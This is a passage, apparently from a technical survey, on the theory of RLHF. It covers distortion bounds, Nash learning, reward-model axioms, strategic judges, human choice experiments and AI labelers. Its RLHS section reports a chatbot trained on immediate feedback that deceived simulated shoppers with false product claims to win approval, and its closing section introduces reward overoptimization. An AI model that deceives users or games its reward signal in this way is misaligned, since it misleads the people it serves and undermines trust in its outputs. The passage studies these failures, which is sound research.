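Suppose each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about β/2 when β is large, and 2.34 at β = 4.6. The proof uses a population like the following one, with β = 4.6.

| Response | Utility for 18.7% of users | Utility for 81.3% of users | Average utility |
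|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.187 |
| Every other response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.081 |

The small group picks A over any rival 99% of the time, and the large group picks it 39% of the time. Overall, A wins exactly half its comparisons. All the other pairs split evenly too, so the data don't show which response is A. A method that has to choose among hundreds of responses will almost always pick a different one, and users then get less than half the utility that A would give them.

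The sigmoid causes the loss because it flattens out. A utility difference of 0.1 moves a user's choices 11 percentage points away from an even split. A difference of 1 is ten times as large but moves them only 49 points. Comparisons therefore understate strong preferences, and more so as β rises and choices become less noisy.

### What RLHF can lose

Without a KL penalty, RLHF trains the policy to write the response with the highest Borda score every time. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of this policy is at most the square of the unavoidable factor. This upper bound is 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable factor. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis.

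The square arises because the Borda score compares responses only indirectly. The proof first compares the winner with an average rival, then that rival with the response with the highest average utility. Each step can lose a factor of 2.34.

A limit on KL divergence can make things much worse. The next table adapts another of their constructions to β = 4.6.

| Response | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
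|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |

Suppose that almost every comparison in the dataset involves C, but the starting model almost never writes C, and the KL limit keeps it rare. Nearly all of the policy's outputs are then A or B. The reward model scores B higher because B beats C slightly more often than A does. Although 69% of users would prefer A to B, the dataset contains too few direct comparisons between them to affect the fit. The policy learns to write B, and users get about a fifth of the utility that A would give them.

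In a similar population with β = 10, where one user in 5,000 likes B, the loss is a factor of about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in this way. They also find that the distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

### Nash learning as a game between two policies

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 that has no scores at all, called Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison minus its probability of losing. Training looks for a policy whose payoff is as high as possible against its worst opponent:

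Nash policy = the π that maximises [ the minimum over opponents π′ of P(π beats π′) − P(π′ beats π) ]

Both players must stay within the same KL limit, so they have the same options. Neither can therefore guarantee a positive payoff, but the Nash policy guarantees at least zero, meaning it wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any permitted opponent.

In the softened version of rock-paper-scissors, each move beats the next with probability 2/3, so a win gives a payoff of 1/3. Let the policy play the three moves with probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S. Its payoffs are

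- against rock: (p_P − p_S)/3
- against paper: (p_S − p_R)/3
- against scissors: (p_R − p_P)/3

These add up to zero, so the smallest is negative unless all three are zero. The best policy therefore plays each move a third of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the three moves equal scores, so RLHF leaves the starting model unchanged in this case.

The methods differ when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time and C beats A 67% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so RLHF without a KL penalty always writes A, which loses to C 67% of the time. The Nash policy writes A 23% of the time, B 23% and C 55%. Each response then has an expected payoff of zero against the policy, so no opponent can beat it on average. If one response beats every other by majority, as blue does in the example with five judges and three colours, the Nash policy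 without a KL limit writes only that response.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. The proof bounds the sigmoid with straight lines. Let L = 1/4 be its slope at zero, and let ℓ = (sigmoid(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

sigmoid(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L·u − ℓ·v)

Now let the Nash policy play against the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side, averaged over users and responses, is at least zero. The right side must be too, which gives

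(average utility of the best policy) / (average utility of the Nash policy) ≤ L/ℓ

L/ℓ equals the unavoidable factor, which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. Nash learning loses this factor only once because it compares its policy directly with the best one. The result holds for any starting model, KL limit and choice of pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. At β = 4.6, the guarantee is only 43% of the best achievable average utility.

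Nash learning is also harder to run. A reward model can rank 100 responses by scoring each one once. Nash learning needs a win rate for any pair of responses that the two policies might produce, and 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. The opponent also keeps changing during training. In simple algorithms for such games, the players can circle around the solution, and only the average of many successive policies approaches it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mentions a method called EGPO whose final policy converges, which avoids having to store and average many language models.

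### When the comparisons come from the starting model

The exponential loss depends on a mismatch. C appeared in nearly every comparison, but the starting model hardly ever wrote it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, prove that without such a mismatch, a version of RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion of at most a constant times β. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the conditions of the theorem:

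- Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the same β of at least 1.
- Both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the starting model.
- The reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons.
- Developers clip the fitted rewards, cutting off extreme values, before they train the policy.

In the example with A, B and C, comparisons drawn from the starting model would seldom include C. Most would be between A and B, and since 69% of users prefer A, A would get the higher score.

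Oko and colleagues also cover cases where the responses in the comparisons don't perfectly match the starting model's. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the starting model. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is β × B, up to constant and logarithmic factors. B is about 3 if the frequencies differ by a factor of at most 20, and only about 6 if they differ by a factor of up to 400. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

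This answers the most alarming result about RLHF, but Nash learning still has an advantage because its bound is an exact factor that holds for any dataset. The bound for RLHF includes an unspecified constant and requires particular data. Real datasets meet that requirement only partly. For example, those for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and for Llama 3 include responses that people wrote or edited.

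### Who gets the utility

A policy can do well on average and still serve a minority badly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows how strongly RLHF favours the majority when there are two possible responses. RLHF multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by s^(1/λ), where s is the share of people who prefer that response and λ is the KL weight. If 60% of people prefer A, the starting model writes A and B equally often, and λ is 0.1, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time. With Nash learning and no KL limit, the policy would always write A.

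A system that has information about its users can give different people different responses. Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) assume that the system has data on which of several groups each user belongs to. If the groups didn't overlap, developers could run Nash learning once for each. But one user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with little data.

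The algorithm keeps one distribution over responses for each group. A user's responses come from a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the distributions and weights of that user's groups, and the final policy averages the policies from all the training rounds. As comparisons accumulate, every group's distortion, measured against the best single distribution for that group, falls to the unavoidable factor or below. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to write it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

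Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as true utilities. They simulated one comparison per person and measured the results on people left out of training. For each method, they recorded the distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of six answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
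| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second column comes from a language model that played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" In the coffee study, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but served the worst-off group less well than random choice did.

These comparisons contained no noise except in ties, and the theoretical bound is infinite without noise. When the researchers added noise with β = 4, the group-based algorithm's worst distortion for coffee was 1.09, compared with a bound of 2.07. Distortion with actual preferences can therefore be much lower than the theoretical worst case. But both studies used a handful of fixed responses instead of a language model, and neither included RLHF.

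### When everyone prefers the response with the lower score

The distortion results assume that each response's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, the fit never reverses a unanimous preference if each judge has a consistent ranking and compares every pair. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher average win rate and gets the higher score. Neural networks compute scores with shared weights, so this guarantee can fail for them.

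Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that compute a weighted sum of a response's features. They test them against two requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every judge prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- **Majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

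They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both, as can a wide range of other convex losses.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with one judge and three responses. In the version below, each response has two features. The judge values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1, and so ranks the responses A, C, B. The reward model can choose any two weights whose squares add up to 1.

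| Response | Features | Value to the judge | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The weights with the lowest loss are about 0.998 and 0.055, and they put B above C, although the only judge prefers C. Because the weights are limited, a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other. A differs widely from both B and C, mainly in the first feature, so a large weight on that feature lowers the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C are so close together that ordering them wrongly adds little to the loss. The judge's own weights, scaled to meet the limit, would order all three pairs correctly, but their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights.

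Without the limit, the model could scale up its weights and get every pair right. The example by Ge and colleagues has no explicit limit, because disagreement between judges has the same effect. A majority of judges value the two features at 1 and 1, and the rest value them at −1 and 0. The main responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so a large gap between two scores fits one group's judgements badly, whichever response scores higher. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which puts all the weight on the first feature.

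Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, which barely changes the fit. If the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer it to the original, but it gets a lower score because its first feature is lower.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the judges as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be more helpful and more harmless than another and still get a lower score. This reading makes the result more relevant, because one response will often be better than another on each of a few principles, while a large crowd of people will rarely all prefer the same response.

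A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the networks' weights. Three judges and two features are enough in both cases. However, the counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, and a polynomial of degree 10 needs 112 carefully placed ones. The theorems therefore show that each of these models can fail, but not that a large network trained on ordinary data is likely to.

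Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum rewards regain Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. In the one-judge example, two of these differences point in nearly the same direction and are much longer than the third. Real datasets don't meet the condition either, but developers could get closer to it by selecting or reweighting comparisons. Majority consistency can fail even when the condition holds.

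Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. Training on majority votes restores majority consistency, but they prove that any rule that learns a weighted-sum reward from majorities alone must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They construct a voting rule that satisfies both requirements, but it doesn't minimise a loss, so it is harder to fit into the way developers train reward models.

### Why another theorem reaches the opposite conclusion

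*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, by Xiao and colleagues, seems to contradict these results. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF satisfies majority consistency if a single judge labels each comparison. Ge and colleagues instead have every judge rank all the responses.

Part of the difference comes from the number of judgements per pair. With one judgement per pair, each recorded choice is also the recorded majority, so a fit that follows the choices follows the majorities too. If all the judges compare every pair, even free scores can contradict a majority, as they did for red and blue in the colour example.

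The other difference is whether each response's score can be set independently. The one-judge example also has exactly one judgement per pair, and its majorities form a consistent ranking, but the fit still reverses B and C because the scores share a limited set of weights. Collecting one judgement per pair therefore doesn't prevent such reversals when the reward model isn't flexible enough to fit the judgements.

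### Judges who misreport

All these results assume that judges choose honestly. But a judge who wants to influence the policy can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly pick it 73% of the time, but picking it every time raises A's win rate. Judges can also rank a strong rival last, as those who favoured blue could do to red.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A rule then has this property exactly when, for each person, the others' reports alone determine a menu of possible policies and the rule adopts that person's favourite from the menu.

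One such rule takes a separate majority vote on which answer people prefer for each question the system will face. Another picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the Pell Grant example, the system would never mention the grant under majority vote, but would mention it 20% of the time under random selection. Exaggerating has no effect under either rule, but only because both ignore how much people care.

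Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that works with noisy pairwise labels and removes most of the incentive to misreport. It fits a separate reward model for each judge and takes the median of the models' scores. If three judges' estimates for a response are 1, 2 and 3, and the third judge inflates theirs to 30, the average rises from 2 to 11, but the median stays at 2. The method requires a record of which judge made each comparison.

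### Telling groups of judges apart

Many datasets don't record who judged what. Raheja and Pochhi, crediting Qin and colleagues, report that pairwise comparisons in such datasets can't reveal the different types of judge, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

Two populations with different rankings can produce the same pairwise win rates. Suppose half the judges in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so single comparisons from anonymous judges can't distinguish them, however many we collect. Three responses have six possible rankings, and three pairwise win rates are too few to determine how common each ranking is. If each judge ranks all three responses, we can count the rankings and easily tell the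 populations apart.

Several comparisons from the same judge can give similar information if the dataset shows that they came from the same judge. A judge who prefers A to B and B to C can belong to the first population but not to the second. Noise makes it harder to tell types of judges apart, because an unusual ranking may be a mistake rather than a sign of another type. Gölz and colleagues cite results showing that some mixtures of noisy judges are impossible to separate even with rankings of several responses.

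## Choice experiments and annotators' records

Much of the evidence on how often people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people to choose between gambles. A gamble has few features, and an experimenter can offer the same pair many times to measure how often a person picks each gamble. Datasets for language models contain the judgements that developers train on, but they rarely include the same person's answer to the same question twice.

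### People change their minds

Several decades of experiments, reviewed in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), support the assumption that choices are probabilistic. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same gambles repeatedly while varying the prize. The acceptance rate rose with the prize along a smooth S-shaped curve, rather than jumping from 0% to 100% at some prize. In later studies, people who saw the same pair of gambles twice changed their choice about 25% of the time when the gambles had similar average payoffs.

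In a larger experiment by John Hey (2001), 53 people made the same 100 choices between two gambles in each of five sessions. They changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two. Individual rates ranged from 1% to 21%, and only one person made identical choices in the last three sessions. Some of these changes may reflect indifference, because participants always had to pick one of the gambles.

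### Preferences that depend on the rival

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that each option has one score. Any model based on this idea implies strong stochastic transitivity, under which people who prefer A to B and B to C prefer A to C at least as strongly. Rieskamp and colleagues report three experiments in which this condition failed in 25% of triples of money gambles, 26% of triples of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% of triples of celebrities whom people might like to talk to for an hour.

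These percentages overstate the problem, because measured rates contain sampling error. If people picked at random, the true rates would satisfy the condition exactly, but about three quarters of the measured triples would violate it. Violations that a theory predicts in advance are better evidence against the condition.

One such case involves three gambles with almost the same average payoff. Gamble A gives a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50, and C a 9% chance of $9.70. The table compares people's preferences with the Bradley-Terry fit when each pair appears equally often.

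| Pair | People who prefer the first gamble | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 59% | 49% |
| B and C | 72% | 62% |
| A and C | 51% | 61% |

The fit puts B slightly above A, although most people prefer A to B and a narrow majority prefer A to C. B scores higher because it is chosen in 56.5% of its comparisons on average, against 55% for A. The usual explanation for B's large margin over C is that the two have similar chances of winning, so people concentrate on the prizes, where B is far ahead. A doesn't resemble either alternative in this way. Responses to one prompt often resemble each other too, and a judge comparing two nearly identical drafts will notice whatever differs between them.

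In another experiment, Jerome Busemeyer (1985) compared two gambles by having people choose between each one and a guaranteed outcome. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but A's payoffs varied by about 5 cents and B's by about 50.

| Rival | Chose A over the rival | Chose B over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of 1 cent | 75% | 56% |
| A certain gain of 1 cent | 30% | 50% |

A should score 0.86 higher than B based on its record against the certain loss, but 0.85 lower based on its record against the certain gain. A one-cent difference is easier to notice next to A's small payoffs than next to B's, so choices involving A respond more sharply to it. Xing's model of limited attention describes this with a choice sharpness β that varies from pair to pair. The problem arises even when people choose between only two options, so showing judges only two responses at a time doesn't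 avoid it.

### Tversky's intransitive gamblers

A preference cycle is a more serious failure, because no set of scores can even rank the majority's choice higher in every pair. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed an experiment to produce cycles. He expected people to ignore small differences on one feature and decide by another, but to decide by the first feature once the difference was large enough to notice.

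Tversky used five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing a with e.

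Of 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six produced cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction, and the cycles were statistically significant for five by his test.

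One student choosing between gambles picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that the student would pick a over e more than 99% of the time, but the student did so 15% of the time. Another student later described the method as taking the larger prize when the gambles were close and the better chance when they were far apart. A judge of chatbot answers could produce the same pattern by choosing the better-written answer unless the difference in accuracy was obvious.

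The experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because Tversky picked the participants and spaced the gambles to produce cycles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he increased the differences in the chance of winning.

### Cycles from preferences that vary

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that most of these cycles could come from people whose ranking is consistent at every moment but changes over time. In their example, an academic meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, always at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. Ranking places by distance can't produce a cycle on any one day, but over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop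 over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

This account can still be wrong, because a mixture of rankings must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. If each choice follows a ranking drawn from a fixed mixture of rankings, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, A also ranks above C. The person should therefore prefer A to C at least 80% of the time, so a measured rate of 70% would rule out the mixture.

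When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of the eight students fell outside these limits, but only one by more than chance could readily explain. Of 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, 12 fell outside the limits. Four of those did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles. One student violated the limits significantly in both sets with cash prizes, and nobody did in the set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals.

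The result supports the consistency of people's preferences, but not the Bradley-Terry model. If A is preferred to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time, a mixture allows any rate from 80% to 100% for A over C, while the Bradley-Terry model requires 99%. The academic's choices again form the softened rock-paper-scissors cycle. The student who picked a over e only 15% of the time also passes the test for a mixture. For a reward model, a judge's changing state of mind is another kind of hidden context.

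Researchers still disagree about whether individuals' choices are consistent. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares both accounts on Tversky's data and four replications. In its preferred model, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can produce real cycles. Earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications had found strong evidence against the mixture of rankings for about a quarter of participants. But for four of Tversky's eight students, conventional tests accept both a model with cycles and one without. Even 20 choices per pair from one person can be too few to tell whether that person's preferences contain cycles, and a typical preference dataset has one choice per pair from all annotators combined.

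### When a third option changes the choice

Other experiments add an option that almost nobody wants. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a study by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and another group could also choose a plain pen.

| Option | Without the plain pen | With the plain pen |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 64% | 52% |
| Nice pen | 36% | 46% |
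| Plain pen | not offered | 2% |

Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the money and the nice pen fixed, so the nice pen's share should have fallen to about 35%. Instead, it rose by ten points. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that the effect also breaks a weaker rule, that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular.

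*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* reports that researchers have found the attraction effect in choices between gambles, in judgements about shapes, and even in animals. Some researchers have recently doubted that it is robust in consumers' choices, but *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) finds it in a large record of British wine purchases. The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often, so experienced judges might also be less susceptible, although judging text is a different task from buying wine.

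A decoy has to be a third option, so the decoy effect can't occur when judges see only two responses. It matters when developers collect rankings or choices from longer lists and then split them into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If a list contains a good answer and a slightly worse copy of it, the copy may lead a judge to rank the good answer above a different one that would have beaten it in a direct comparison. The extracted pair looks like an ordinary pairwise judgement, so the training data don't show what else the judge saw.

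### What agreement rates can mean

Records from annotation projects show how often two people choose the same response, which would be 50% of the time if they guessed. Ouyang and colleagues' trained annotators for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, as did the researchers who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. A separate InstructGPT group, whose labels Ouyang and colleagues did not use for training, agreed 77% of the time. For Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

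These rates are hard to compare because agreement depends on the pairs as well as the judges. Two responses from the same policy may be nearly equal in quality, so even careful judges can disagree about them. The same agreement rate can also have very different explanations. The table shows the calculations for three explanations of a 73% rate.

| Why judges agree 73% of the time | The same judge agrees when asked again | Five judges all agree |
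|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same response but picks it only 84% of the time | 73% | 42% |
| 84% of judges always pick one response, and 16% always pick the other | 100% | 42% |
| Everyone always agrees on 46% of pairs and picks at random on the rest | 73% | 49% |

Asking five people about each pair can show whether judges choose at random on some pairs or favor one option 84% of the time on every pair. It can't distinguish mistakes from disagreement, because five different people give the same pattern of choices in both cases. Distinguishing them requires asking the same judge again or following the same judge across many related pairs. Bradley and Terry's pork data could reveal a difference in taste because each taster judged every pair repeatedly.

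When each pair is judged only once, none of the quantities in the table can be measured directly. A reward model can still learn from similar pairs that judges pick one kind of response 84% of the time, and the loss is then lowest at a score gap of 1.66. The gap is the same whether the other 16% of choices are mistakes or the settled preference of a minority. More data of the same kind would make the 84% estimate more precise, but it would not show why the other 16% of choices differ.

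### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Training and checking judges can reduce carelessness. If a request is ambiguous, a developer may want the model to ask what the user meant. If people differ in taste, the model may need to give different answers to different users.

The gambling experiments roughly show how much people's choices vary when the request is clear. Participants knew what they were choosing and could win real money, but still changed between about 10% and 25% of their choices. The higher figure is close to the 27% disagreement between two researchers judging summaries. If people are as inconsistent when they judge text, much of the disagreement between annotators could come from each person's own inconsistency. But the higher rate comes from gambles that experimenters chose to be close in value, so it is not an estimate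 for text.

There is also evidence that people's values really differ. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in a crash. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. The largest component covered 59% of the comparisons and favoured saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favoured saving doctors and executives over them. The remaining 15% followed another ordering.

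These shares count comparisons and aren't linked to individual people, so one person may have contributed to more than one component. The components also depend on the assumption that each follows the Bradley-Terry model. Still, a 26% share that nearly reverses the main ordering is hard to attribute to carelessness, since careless choices would have no ordering of their own. Moral dilemmas probably divide people more than most requests to a chatbot do. The proportions of carelessness, ambiguity and taste will vary with the prompts, so a figure for one dataset may not apply to another.

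### Order and length

A judge's choice may also depend on how the pair is presented. Suppose response A deserves a score one point higher than response B, but judges unconsciously add a point to whichever response comes first. They then pick A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second.

If each order appears equally often, A wins 69% of the time, and the fitted score gap is 0.80 instead of 1. Randomising the order therefore prevents the bias from favouring either response, but the bias still shrinks the gap. If one source of responses always comes first, the bonus also raises its scores. Regenwetter and colleagues randomised the side of the screen for each gamble, and Chawla and colleagues showed every pair to their AI judges in both orders.

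A preference for length is harder to remove, because a response has the same length wherever it appears. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such choices perfectly, as in Xing's example of judges who favour short answers. Correcting for length afterwards, as Stiennon and colleagues did, requires deciding how much length is worth, since a longer summary may also contain more useful information. The choices alone can't show whether judges like detail or just have the impression that long answers are thorough.

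### Judging before and after the consequences

Some answers can't be judged well until someone acts on them. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's television recommendation, then find that the television lacks the feature they wanted. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when judges give feedback before or after learning the outcome.

The main experiment simulated a shop. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and a simulated customer had to rely on what the chatbot said about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 therefore got 0.8.

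A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played both the customer and the judge. It compared pairs of conversations, making 11,000 judgements for each task. In one condition, the judge gave its preference straight after the conversation. In the other, it first saw a simulation of what happened after the customer's decision.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With feedback after the outcome, utility rose and ended above zero, and the chatbot trained this way said truthfully that no television on offer had 8K resolution. The same pattern held for restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In a study with human participants, people who used the chatbots trained on feedback after the outcome did better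 and were more satisfied.

This failure arose because the judges had been misled about the facts, not because of the Bradley-Terry assumption. A single score could describe their immediate choices accurately and still be a bad training target. The experiment makes the problem easy to produce, since the customer can't check any of the chatbot's claims and a language model makes most of the judgements. It shows how the damage can occur, but a judge who can look up a product's features would be harder to mislead.

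### AI judges and several orderings

Language models now supply many of the preference labels used in training. Their consistency is easier to test than people's because a researcher can ask a model the same question as often as needed. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each, or 1,225 pairs per task. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in the Moral Machine, the larger of two American cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

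The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then subtracted the shortfall that sampling error would produce under a single ordering. With the wording and order fixed, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. Most values were between 1 and 9 points. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

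They then compared a single Bradley-Terry model with a mixture of up to five, in which

P(A over B) = sum over k of w_k · [ a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) · sigmoid(r_k(A) − r_k(B)) ]

Here w_k is the weight of ordering k, r_k gives its scores, and a_k is the chance of a random answer. With one ordering and a_k set to 0.1, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to model human mistakes. To check that the extra orderings did more than fit noise, the researchers removed a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the win rates of the removed pairs. They repeated this until every pair had been removed once.

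The mixture predicted at least as well as the single model in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and cities, though the paper only plots it and gives no figures. The next table gives the effective number of orderings for three of the models. This number is 2 when two orderings have equal weight, and only slightly above 1 when the second has little weight.

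| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

Extra orderings can reflect mistakes rather than different values. Cities have a correct order, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, so the mixture describes a persistent mistake about one city. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell from the same fit whether an ordering represents a point of view or a confusion.

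Allowing several orderings also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. OLMo's choices about half-lives fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by 7.7 points more than chance would predict, but the fit assigned them a single ordering. The researchers note that errors shared between similar items could look like a mixture, in which case a model with more orderings might predict the choices better without describing how they arise.

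The study doesn't test how people judge chatbot responses. Xing analysed Chatbot Arena votes, in which people do compare such responses, and found that they departed only slightly from what a single score would predict. However, pooling votes over many prompts could hide larger failures on particular prompts.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles that of the largest component in the human Moral Machine data, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the model has no counterpart to the ordering behind 26% of the human comparisons. If a developer replaced the human judges with this model, the labels would be more consistent, partly because they would leave out a minority's values.

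## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Nobody can observe the true score behind a person's choices, so experiments with human judges can't measure exactly how far a learned score departs from it. Researchers therefore replace the person with something whose score they can compute. Ziegler and colleagues used a program, while later studies mostly use a gold model, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the true ones. The gold model picks the winner of each pair, and the researchers fit a smaller reward model to those choices. They then optimise responses for the smaller model's score and check how the gold model scores those responses.

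In some studies the gold model always picks the response with the higher score, and in others the researchers sample its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Either way its preferences fit a single score, so if the policy goes wrong, the cause must be limited data, the network or the training. These experiments therefore isolate problems of fitting and optimisation, and reveal little about human choice. Gold models also usually learn from human comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, which has already averaged out the annotators' disagreements.

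### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these studies. Its gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The team used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher score as preferred, and kept a tenth for testing. The learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

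The team optimised against the learned scores using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the team keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses without changing the policy's weights, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

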